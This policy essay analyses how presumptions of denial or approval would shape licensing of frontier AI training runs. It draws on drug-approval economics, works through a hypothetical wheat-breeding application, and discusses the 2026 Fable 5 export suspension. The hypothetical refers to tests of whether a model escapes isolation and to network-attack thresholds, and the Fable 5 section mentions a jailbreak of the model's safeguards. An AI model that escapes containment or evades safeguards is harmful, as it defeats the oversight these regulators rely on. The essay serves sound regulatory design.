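A developer can read the agency's rule for judging applications before it writes one. The presumption in that rule affects the chance of approval for both dangerous and safe runs, and the developer compares that chance with the cost of applying. If it applies, it must decide how many tests to run, which results to submit, and whether a smaller or more familiar run would be easier to license. Reviewers therefore never see a random sample of the runs developers want to do.

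Economists have worked out much of this for drugs, where a company pays for trials and an agency decides whether the results are good enough. The claim that their findings also apply to AI developers is a prediction.

### When a dangerous run is worth applying for

Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, models a company that knows whether its product is bad and an agency that does not. The company has to pay for a trial before it sees the result. The agency announces in advance what result it will accept, and both sides know the cost of the trial and the value of approval. Let *w* be the chance that the agency wrongly approves a bad product, *G* the company's private gain from approval and *C* the cost of applying. A company with a bad product applies only if

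*wG* > *C*.

The agency can therefore deter applications for bad products by keeping *w*, the chance of wrongful approval, below *C*/*G*, the cost of applying divided by the value of approval. Suppose a training application costs $20 million to prepare and the license is worth $2 billion to the developer. The chance of wrongful approval then has to be below 1 percent. At 5 percent, a developer that knew its run was dangerous would spend $20 million for an expected gain of $100 million.

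A review can be good enough to meet the social approval threshold but much too weak to deter developers with dangerous runs. In the earlier example, only 200 of the 10,000 applications were dangerous, so a regulator could approve runs that passed a review even if 23 percent of dangerous runs also passed. But a 23 percent chance of gaining $2 billion is worth $460 million, so developers with dangerous runs have a strong reason to apply. If they submitted another 200 dangerous runs, a run that passed would have nearly a 1 percent chance of causing grave harm, about twice the limit.

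Large private gains weaken the filter. With the same $20 million cost, the highest chance of wrongful approval that still deters an application is 10 percent for a gain of $200 million, but 0.1 percent for a gain of $20 billion. *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (Tetenov, 2017) makes a similar calculation for drugs. The last phase of trials cost an average of $119.2 million and approval was worth about $802 million, so the limit was 14.9 percent. For a drug in the top tenth by sales, it falls to 2.7 percent.

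*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) shows how the filter can fail when approval is valuable enough. In its example, a $10 million trial leads to approval for 80 percent of effective drugs and 5 percent of ineffective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug would lose $5 million on average, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company would gain $40 million on average, so it does. If companies then test 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56 percent of approved drugs would be ineffective.

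The filter would probably be weaker for training than for drugs, because a drug company pays for its trials before the agency decides, whereas a developer pays for the training run, its largest expense, after it gets a license. The cost of a data center it has already built doesn't deter it from applying either, because that money is gone whether or not it applies. The only cost that could deter it is that of preparing the application, which is likely to be small compared with the value of a frontier model.

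Deterrence also depends on what the developer believes. Under further mathematical conditions, Tetenov extends the result to companies that are unsure about their products. He assumes, however, that their beliefs are reasonable given what they know. A developer that sincerely underestimates the danger will apply anyway.

He recommends full deterrence mainly for an agency that fears an almost unlimited supply of bad proposals. Few companies can afford a frontier run, so a training regulator might have some idea of how many proposals are dangerous. In his model, such a regulator sets a slightly looser standard, approving more good proposals but also some proposals whose harms slightly outweigh their benefits.

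### Fees, deposits and fines

A legislature can strengthen the filter by making it more expensive to apply with a dangerous run. Suppose the agency wrongly approves 5 percent of dangerous runs and correctly approves 95 percent of safe ones, and the cost and gain are still $20 million and $2 billion. The table shows the amount above which a developer that knows its run is dangerous would not apply, assuming that safe developers hide nothing and auditors never wrongly accuse them.

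| Measure | Amount needed | Average cost to a safe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Fee that every applicant pays | $80 million | $80 million |
| Deposit that the developer loses if refused | $84 million | $4 million |
| Fine for hiding a danger, if auditors catch half of all offenders, licensed or not | $160 million | None |
| Fine for hiding a danger, if auditors check only licensed runs and catch half | $3.2 billion | None |

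A fee costs safe and dangerous applicants the same amount, while a deposit falls mostly on dangerous runs because the agency refuses them more often. A safe developer that expected to gain only $100 million would drop out if it had to pay an $80 million fee, but could still afford to risk the deposit.

That advantage shrinks under a strict presumption of denial, because the agency also refuses many safe runs for lack of evidence. If it refused half of the safe runs, a safe developer would lose $42 million on average. A law could avoid this by making developers forfeit the deposit only when the agency finds that they hid something.

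The two fines differ so much because only one dangerous run in 20 gets a license. An agency that also audits refused applications can deter the same developer with a fine one-twentieth as large. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, and a fine for hiding a danger does not apply to a developer that never looked for one.

In practice, fees are much too small to deter anyone with a valuable product. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, report that the FDA charged $573,500 in fiscal 2004 for a new drug application with clinical data. The agency had estimated in 1992 that companies might earn an average of $10 million for each extra month on the market, so the fee equals less than two days of earnings. It was meant to pay for more reviewers and faster decisions.

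In Carpenter and Ting's model, high fees lead to more wrongful approvals because the agency takes a company's willingness to pay as a sign that the product is good and approves more readily. Tetenov's agency avoids this mistake because it commits to a standard beforehand. A training law with a large fee or deposit should therefore also fix the standard of proof, so that officials cannot relax it for developers who have paid.

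Reducing the reward for doubtful applications can also deter dangerous ones. Bates and colleagues propose capping the applicant's profit according to the strength of its evidence. If applying costs $20 million and a dangerous run has a 5 percent chance of wrongful approval, its developer would not expect to profit from seeking a license worth $400 million or less. An agency cannot easily cap profits, but it could allow a smaller run or a narrower use when the evidence is weak. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) describes a drug regulator that similarly decides how widely a company may market a treatment.

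The regulator could also let applicants choose between several procedures. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) describes a menu of tests at different costs, designed so that each applicant's choice reveals something about its private beliefs. A training agency might offer a faster review to developers who put down a larger deposit. A developer that doubted its own run would be less willing to accept.

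### How much evidence developers gather

Developers should submit fewer applications under a presumption of denial than under a presumption of approval, with more evidence in each. Either presumption could create more total work for the agency. For example, thirty short applications that take two months of staff time each need 60 months in total, while ten long ones that take nine months each need 90. Length is also a poor measure of quality, because a developer that does not know what will persuade the agency may send everything it has.

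*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) explains why applicants tend to submit only the minimum evidence. In its model, a company pays for research step by step, and the company and the agency start with the same information and both see the results. The company earns the same from approval whether the product is good or bad. If it can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request, it does research until the evidence is just strong enough to persuade the agency. If early results are poor, it gives up once further research would cost more than the chance of approval is worth.

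Developers need to submit only the test results the law requires under a presumption of approval, but they need enough evidence to show that the risk is within the legal limit under a presumption of denial. If that limit is 0.5 percent, the agency should expect many developers to submit an estimate of 0.4 percent and few to keep testing to find out whether the risk is really 0.1 percent.

A stricter agency does not always get more evidence. Henry and Ottaviani consider an agency that can keep asking for more research until it is satisfied. Its standard ends up higher, but companies abandon research sooner because approval is harder to reach. If the agency can commit in advance to a fixed standard, it should choose a lower one, which benefits both sides because companies continue their research for longer. A presumption of denial with a fixed, published standard might therefore produce better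 evidence than one where developers have to guess the standard.

Their model also gives some support to lighter control. When research is costly or delay is harmful, society can do better if the company decides when to stop researching and the other side can only accept or reject. They compare this with the early days of American drug regulation, when doctors and patients could refuse a drug if they were not convinced by it. People outside an AI company cannot refuse a training run, so the comparison does little to justify letting a developer train without an agency's permission.

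*Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan, 2022) models an agency that can change its standard as results arrive. The company can quit at any time, the agency sees every result, and the two sides make no payments to each other. The best rule starts with a fixed standard and lowers it when poor results are about to make the company give up. In AI training, an agency that could tolerate a risk of 0.5 percent might start with a limit of 0.2 percent and raise it toward 0.5 percent if the developer was close to abandoning a promising project.

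Relaxing the standard makes approvals after long experimentation more likely to be mistaken. An agency that licenses training runs would probably have less reason than a drug agency to accept that. If the developer quits, society loses a possible benefit, but nobody is exposed to the training run's risks.

McClellan's other result seems more useful for licensing training runs. When a company privately knows how promising its product is, the agency can offer a fast track with an easier standard at first and a harder one if the results turn bad. A developer might have to show a risk below 0.5 percent on the fast track and below 0.3 percent on the ordinary route. If its small test models then did badly, the fast-track developer would have to show a risk below 0.1 percent. Developers with serious doubts would prefer the ordinary route, because they would expect to end up facing the harder standard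 on the fast track. This lets the agency separate confident developers from doubtful ones without charging a fee, but only if it can see the bad results.

Applicants may also choose how large a test to run. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) finds that a company whose product is worse than existing ones submits the least data the rules allow, because more data would cost more and make the product's failure easier to see.

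The same reasoning applies to safety tests. If each test has an independent 10 percent chance of exposing a dangerous run, the run passes all of them 59 percent of the time with five tests and 0.5 percent of the time with 50. With a $20 million cost and a $2 billion gain, requiring 44 tests would deter a developer that knew the run was dangerous. Real tests overlap, so the agency would need more tests or more varied ones, but a minimum testing requirement can deter dangerous applications under either presumption.

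### Evidence from drug applications

Carpenter and Ting's model adds the choice of when to apply. A company starts out knowing more than the agency about how good its product is, and can run up to two public experiments before it applies or gives up. Companies with the best private information and early results tend to apply first, while the others withdraw or keep experimenting. The agency can deter the worst products, but it has trouble telling those just below its standard from those just above, so it wrongly approves some and wrongly rejects others.

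The model predicts that wrongful approvals after short development will be more common for large companies, which can experiment cheaply. Experiments are expensive for small companies, so one with a weak product is tempted to apply early instead of testing further, and the agency is more suspicious of small companies' early applications. After long development, the agency trusts small companies more because they have kept paying for expensive experiments, so more of its wrongful approvals should involve them.

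Carpenter and Ting tested these predictions on FDA decisions. They looked for signs of wrongful approval in later safety changes to the labels of 196 drugs and in foreign withdrawals among 1,071 drugs. In both datasets, mistakes on drugs with long development became less common as the larger companies grew in size and experience, as the model predicts. The evidence on drugs with short development is weak. Company size had a clear effect in a sample of 18 drugs, but not in a larger sample of 34 or in the foreign withdrawal data.

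Of the 16,723 drugs in their database that had reached clinical development, companies submitted only 2,789, or 17 percent, to the FDA for approval. The FDA's standard doesn't necessarily explain why the others weren't submitted, since companies also abandon drugs that fail in trials, and some drugs were still in development.

None of these data show what a different presumption would have done, because new drugs needed the FDA's approval throughout the period. Carpenter and Ting did not examine chemical or export licensing. Exporters are reportedly reluctant to apply when they expect a denial, which fits the models but does not show how large the effect is. A better test would compare applications before and after a change of default, such as the 2016 reform for new chemicals.

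### Results that developers leave out

Under either presumption, a developer gains by leaving out bad results unless the law makes it disclose them.

Tetenov argues that repeated trials do not defeat his filter, because a company that would lose money on one trial would also lose money on many. His argument assumes that the company pays the full cost of each trial, but an AI developer can often change a few prompts and repeat an evaluation for very little money. If a dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of passing on each attempt, a developer that makes 20 independent attempts has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one pass to put in its application.

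Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus find in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* that an agency should demand stronger evidence when applicants run many tests, to the extent that extra tests add little to the cost of the research. To do this, the agency has to know how many tests each applicant ran. A training law could require developers to register each evaluation before running it and report every result. McClellan notes that a drug regulator can similarly make results observable by requiring companies to register their experiments.

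However, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) find in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that companies investigate their products more when they are allowed to keep bad news to themselves. Compulsory disclosure gives consumers more of the information companies have, but it may also lead companies to learn less about their products, which can leave society worse off.

A presumption of approval can reward developers for not testing, even when they all obey the disclosure rule. Suppose a developer expects to get a license worth $2 billion and thinks there is a 2 percent chance that an optional test would reveal a serious danger. If it must report the result, and the agency would then refuse the license, running the test lowers the developer's expected gain by $40 million. If it skips the test, it can truthfully state that it knows of no such danger.

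The agency can reduce the cost to a developer of finding a problem by letting it fix the problem and continue with its application. If the fix would cost $100 million, the expected cost of testing falls from $40 million to $2 million. The agency could also run the test itself, at least for dangers it already knows about.

Liability is another solution. Polinsky and Shavell find that compulsory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. A developer with $100 billion to lose would have a strong reason to look for a danger that could cost it everything. A startup with $50 million would have much less to lose, and neither could pay for a $1 trillion disaster.

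### How developers would design the run

A developer can also improve its chances by proposing a smaller run. Suppose it can propose a run of 4 × 10²⁶ operations worth $2 billion, or one of 2 × 10²⁶ worth $600 million. Under a presumption of denial, the larger run might have a 20 percent chance of approval and the smaller one 90 percent. The smaller run then has the higher expected value, $540 million against $400 million. If a presumption of approval raised the chances to 80 and 99 percent, the larger run would have the higher expected value, $1.6 billion against $594 million.

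A presumption of denial should also lead developers to add checkpoints, keep the model away from the internet, and use methods similar to those of earlier runs, because they have more evidence about them. Most of these changes make a run safer. But a developer might also avoid a new method that would make its model easier to monitor, because it could not yet prove that the method worked.

Some changes would only make a run look smaller. A developer might stop training just below the licensing threshold, then improve the model with computation that the law does not count. The agency would receive an application for a smaller run, or none at all, even though the model was as capable as the one it meant to review.

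Under a presumption of approval, a vague plan can help a developer because it gives the agency nothing specific to object to. Developers have less reason to propose checkpoints, since each one might produce evidence that the agency could use to stop the run. A developer might also combine several experiments in one large run to avoid applying again. The law can prevent some of this by setting the checkpoints itself and requiring plans detailed enough for the agency to tell whether the developer has followed them.

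### Careful developers with little to gain

A presumption of denial can deter developers with safe runs while those with dangerous runs still apply. Suppose it raises the cost of preparing an application to $50 million, and leaves a safe run with a 40 percent chance of approval and a dangerous run with a 5 percent chance. A small research group whose safe run would bring it $100 million would lose $10 million on average by applying, so it doesn't apply. A large company whose dangerous run would bring it $2 billion would still gain $50 million on average by applying.

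Hossain and colleagues find the same problem in drug approval, where a strict standard can discourage companies from pursuing effective drugs that would bring in little revenue, such as those for rare diseases. Tetenov points out that the Orphan Drug Act tried to correct this by lowering the cost of their trials and raising the reward for approval.

A government could do something similar for training by paying for part of the safety testing. If it gave each small applicant $30 million, the research group in the example would expect to gain $20 million and would apply. A small group with a dangerous run would still expect to lose $15 million, because its possible gain is too small to justify a 5 percent chance. The same subsidy would be a mistake for the large company, which already has too much reason to apply. Few small groups can afford a frontier run, so the number of good projects lost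 this way may be low.

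## Deciding one application and checking that the presumption works

Suppose a developer applies during a pause to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It wants the model to help plant scientists breed wheat that resists a new strain of stem rust, a fungus that destroys crops. The figures below are invented, but a real application would probably have a similar mixture of strong and weak evidence.

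The security evidence is strong. A government team spent eight weeks trying to break into the cluster that will hold the weights, and failed. The forecast of the model's abilities is much less useful, because the developer expects the finished model to succeed in 15 to 70 percent of attempts on the agency's test of attacks on computer networks, and the agency considers anything above 40 percent dangerous. The developer has tested its isolation plan only once, with its previous model, which did not escape. A plan that failed nine times out of ten would still have a 10 percent chance of passing a single test.

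The necessity claim is plausible but incomplete. Plant scientists have listed 40 problems they need to solve. A smaller model that needs no license solves 22 of them, and the developer expects the larger model to solve about 32.

The agency's staff disagree about the risk. One team puts the overall chance of grave harm at 0.3 percent. Another puts it at 0.9 percent, mainly because it gives more weight to the high end of the forecast. The legal limit is 0.5 percent, as in the specimen clauses.

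### The same file under three policies

Under the specimen presumption of denial, with the necessity requirement added, a licensing officer first finds that the application is incomplete because the developer has not tried connecting an existing model to plant-breeding software, which is on the agency's published list of alternatives. The developer spends three weeks on the comparison and reports that the combination solves 27 problems. The agency's 90-day period begins only after this report.

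The agency's specialists report by day 45. On day 60 the agency sends a notice that it intends to refuse, and the developer has until day 80 to answer. It could repeat the escape test in that time, but it cannot narrow the forecast much without training the model. The director refuses the license on day 90 and gives these reasons:

> The applicant has shown that outsiders are unlikely to steal the weights, but it has not persuaded the Agency that the overall chance of grave harm is below 0.5 percent. Its forecast allows for a 70 percent success rate in network attacks, and one escape test is weak evidence that isolation would hold against a model that capable. The Agency makes no finding on necessity, because the safety ground is sufficient. It would reconsider a smaller run, or this run with a narrower forecast and ten successful escape tests.

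If the director signed nothing, the developer would still have no license, but it could ask a court to order a decision.

Under the presumption of approval, the application is complete when it arrives, provided that the agency's list requires only one escape test. The law does not ask why the developer wants the model. The agency now has 60 days to find specific, credible evidence of danger. The wide forecast is little help, because it mostly reflects what nobody knows about larger models. Staff therefore repeat the escape test four times. An escape would have given the agency a specific defect to rely on, but the model stays inside each time. The director grants the license on day 60:

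> The applicant has submitted a security plan and every listed test result. Staff repeated the escape test four times without an escape. The forecast does not rule out dangerous abilities, but it identifies no defect in this run or this applicant, and staff have found none. The evidence does not persuade the Agency that the overall chance of grave harm is 0.5 percent or more. The Agency grants the license with its standard conditions.

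If the director missed the deadline, the developer could request the license on day 61. The license would take effect on day 75 unless the agency refused it first.

For case-by-case review, suppose the law tells a panel of three officials to weigh security, likely abilities, isolation and need within 90 days. It sets no risk limit and does not say who must persuade whom. The panel reads the same reports and votes two to one for approval:

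> The security evidence weighs strongly in favor of approval. The wide forecast and the applicant's single escape test weigh against it. The purpose is important, although existing tools could serve part of it. On balance, the Agency grants the license. It would have refused if the government team had reached the weights, or if existing tools had solved 35 of the 40 problems.

The dissenting official could agree with everything before "On balance" and still refuse the license. The last sentence is the most useful to later applicants because they can compare their own evidence with it.

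| | Presumption of denial | Case-by-case review | Presumption of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act on the doubt | Developer | Panel, with no rule for settling it | Agency |
| What is missing | A narrower forecast and more escape tests | A way to weigh the factors | Specific evidence of danger |
| Last day to decide | 90 | 90 | 60 |
| If nobody decides | No license, but the developer may go to court | No license, but the developer may go to court | Developer may request the license, which takes effect 14 days later |
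| Full run | Refused | Granted or refused, depending on the panel | Granted |

### A license for the first half

All three agencies could approve a smaller first step. The developer would pretrain the model up to 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, without tools or an outside connection, and then stop. The developer's security evidence directly addresses theft and misuse by insiders, the main dangers at this stage. Suppose the two staff teams now put the risk at 0.1 and 0.3 percent. Both estimates are below the limit, so the developer can overcome even the presumption of denial on safety.

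It must still show necessity under that presumption. The agency could narrow the purpose to the 13 problems that existing tools cannot solve, if the scientists confirm that the breeding program depends on them. Its reasons might read:

> The Agency licenses pretraining up to 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Both staff estimates for this stage are below 0.5 percent, and no listed alternative solves the 13 remaining problems. This license ends at the checkpoint, and the applicant must complete nine more escape tests before it asks to continue.

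Under the presumption of approval, the agency could include the same stop in its standard conditions. The case-by-case panel would have less to disagree about because the evidence is weakest for later stages.

The pause in training also gives the agency a model to examine. If the new forecast for the full run is 20 to 35 percent on the network test, all three agencies can probably let the developer continue. If it is 45 to 65 percent, even the agency that presumes approval has specific evidence for stopping the run. At 25 to 50 percent the result is still unclear, so the presumption matters again. If the half-trained model already solves most of the 13 problems, the second half of the run may be unnecessary.

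### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government gave Anthropic much less procedure than the imaginary developer received when it required a license for access to two finished models. Anthropic had recently released Claude Fable 5, a version of its more powerful Mythos 5 model with safeguards against use for cyberattacks. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed an "individually-validated license" before giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report. He threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it shut off both models for everyone.

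Lutnick cited two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq). A provision of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a license by sending an "is-informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

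The reported letter included instructions for applying but no basis for the restriction and no criteria for granting a license. Under the regulation it cited, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications required by section 744.22(b) with a presumption of denial. But as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, that section concerns military intelligence in particular countries, while the letter covered all foreign nationals. It is therefore unclear whether the presumption would have applied to, say, a hospital in Canada, or what the hospital's supplier would have had to prove.

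Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the evidence. It said officials had described only a narrow "jailbreak," a way around the model's safeguards, and that the demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but only under a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

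Dean Ball, who had advised the White House on technology policy in 2025, was harsher. *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, by thezvi, quotes him as saying that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery," but that it was "simply cartoonish" either way. Ball had a potential conflict of interest, since he announced a move to OpenAI, an Anthropic competitor, at around that time, according to River Page's profile of him in The Free Press. Still, politics was a plausible motive. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and the Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply chain risk," according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*.

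Officials gave several reasons for the order. A senior official said that Anthropic's handling of the vulnerability had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another told Axios that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model should stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defenses, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global 2026).

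These reasons are compatible with a real danger. Officials may also have had good grounds for keeping the details secret, since publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. But none of the reasons includes a threshold for unacceptable risk, so neither Ball nor the government had a standard for judging whether the order was justified. A confidential explanation to Anthropic, like the notice BIS sends before denying an ordinary license, would have kept the details from the public while allowing the company to respond to them.

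Kessler said that BIS had not put the letter through interagency review and was not required to. The government could therefore stop a product used around the world after fewer internal checks than it needs to block a single shipment.

The government ended the restriction in two steps. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), Lutnick wrote on June 26 that "appropriate safeguards" allowed named partners to use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 stayed unavailable. This was similar to a license for a first checkpoint, except that it limited the users instead of the amount of training. On June 30, he withdrew the requirement for both models after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future models. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the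 model's return* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that access to Fable 5 would return the next day.

Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5," according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that BIS had updated its estimate of the risk of diversion and reserved the right to restore the requirement. The updated estimate may have reflected new evidence, Anthropic's promises or both. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell which mattered, and the case does not show other developers what evidence they would need.

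A stated presumption would have made the dispute clearer, though it might not have changed the result. Under a presumption of approval, the government would have had to show that the jailbreak added serious risk beyond what other models already posed. A presumption of denial would have required Anthropic to show that its safeguards were good enough despite the jailbreak. Anthropic thought no developer could achieve perfect resistance, so it could hardly have promised that, and the outcome would have depended on how much remaining risk the law allowed.

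The government's authority was also in doubt. Mayer Brown notes that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. A training license would need a clearer legal basis because a developer can train a model entirely inside the United States without giving any foreigner access to it.

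### Presumptions of denial that become routine approval

A presumption of denial can weaken even if nobody changes the law. Suppose an agency approves three of ten runs in its first year, all because the developers met the risk limit. Three years later it approves eight of ten, six of them under an exception for emergencies. The law still presumes denial, but most developers no longer have to overcome that presumption.

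An exception based on who receives the goods can cover many more transactions than one based on a specific need. The US policy of denying export licenses for Russia has exceptions for safety and humanitarian needs, but it also allows case-by-case review of some goods going to subsidiaries of American companies, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff notes, though this doesn't show that approval became routine. In a training law, an exception for "trusted developers" could eventually cover nearly every applicant.

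A rising approval rate can also mean that developers have learned to produce better evidence, so the agency should record how each approved applicant overcame the presumption. If most relied on successful tests, the presumption may be working well. If most relied on the same exception, the legislature should either narrow it or admit that the policy has changed.

### Presumptions of approval that officials defeat informally

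Officials can stop a project without refusing anything. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers." The June executive order had made cooperation voluntary, but the suspension of Fable 5 had shown what might happen to a company that refused. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models.

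Such a request may be sensible, and OpenAI may have agreed with it, but it leaves no formal refusal that anyone can count or appeal. The agency that licenses training runs should have to record every request it makes to delay, shrink or withdraw a run, including requests by telephone, and give the developer a written copy. It should also publish the number of withdrawn applications and ask each developer privately why it withdrew.

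Repeated questions can have much the same effect. Suppose a training agency stopped the clock while it waited for answers, as the Bureau of Industry and Security does. If it asked six questions that each took 20 days to answer, a 60-day review would last 180 days and still formally meet its deadline. The agency should publish the number of calendar days from first submission to decision, divided into time spent by the agency and time spent by the developer, because a developer can also cause delay by sending incomplete answers.

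### Different decisions on similar facts

Case-by-case review is the hardest of the three policies to check, because officials can explain almost any difference between two decisions. For example, the government restricted Fable 5 by formal order and GPT-5.6 by request within about two weeks of each other. Critics could call that unequal treatment, but officials could point out that the models differed, that Fable 5 was already on the market, and that OpenAI had agreed to a limited release.

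*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) observes that decisions like these can build up until they function as a rule that no one has written down. If the letters are private, the companies bound by the rule may not know what it is. Representative Gregory Meeks made a similar complaint at Kessler's hearing, saying that the administration increasingly made policy through private letters to individual companies.

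An agency could test its consistency by removing the names from 20 real or invented applications and giving them to two panels that do not communicate. If each panel approved half of them at random, the panels would disagree on about ten. If they disagreed on nine, the case-by-case rule would be giving officials almost no guidance. If they disagreed on two, the agency could publish the features of those two applications that caused the disagreement.

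The panels could agree and still both be biased toward familiar methods or large developers, so the agency should include pairs of files that differ only in a detail that shouldn't matter, such as whether the applicant has publicly criticized the government.

### Refusals recorded as returned applications

An agency that returns an application for missing documents may be helping the developer correct it, but it may also be avoiding the reasons and appeal that a refusal requires. Under the export rules, a returned application counts as new when it is resubmitted, so the review period starts over. If an agency returned an application for a training run twice and approved it after a total of 11 months, its statistics could show three applications and one quick approval.

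Suppose the agency receives 12 applications, approves six, refuses one and returns five. If it leaves out the returned ones, its refusal rate is 14 percent. If it returned four of the five after its experts had objected to the safety evidence, it effectively refused about 42 percent. The agency can avoid hiding refusals this way by giving each proposed run a permanent number and tracking the run until the developer gets a license, gives up or receives a formal refusal. The agency should also lose the power to return an application after declaring it complete.

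### What the regulator should publish

The following measures would help outsiders find these failures.

| Measure | Failure it could reveal | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes under each policy | A presumption that no longer affects decisions | Stronger or weaker applications |
| Grounds on which each presumption was overcome | Exceptions that have become routine | A real series of emergencies |
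| Missed deadlines and total calendar days | Delay that works as refusal | Slow answers from developers |
| Returned and withdrawn applications, by run | Hidden refusals | Careless applications |
| Orders and requests made outside the license process | Informal pressure | Urgent new evidence |
| Disagreement between panels on the same file | Inconsistent case-by-case review | Unusually difficult test files |
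| Appeals and reversals | Officials misapplying the rule | Only the strongest cases going to appeal |

A year without reversals on appeal might mean that the agency decided every case well, that developers saw no point in appealing, or that the tribunal always deferred to the agency. If only refused developers can appeal, as in the specimen clauses, reversals can show only wrongful refusals. An independent auditor should therefore reexamine a sample of approvals, including runs that caused no visible trouble.

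Ten or so applications a year are too few for rates to be informative, so the agency should also publish its reasons for every decision, after removing trade secrets and anything that would help an attacker. In a sensitive case, the remaining text may not be enough to judge the decision, so the auditor also needs access to the complete files and any messages between officials and the developer.

The agency can also check the forecasts behind its decisions. Ten runs are too few to test an estimated 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe, but the agency can check whether each finished model's test scores fell within the forecast range it had accepted. If it had given each range a 90 percent chance of containing the score, and only four of ten scores fell inside, that would be strong evidence that it was overconfident. It should then use wider ranges before applying the legal limit to the next application.
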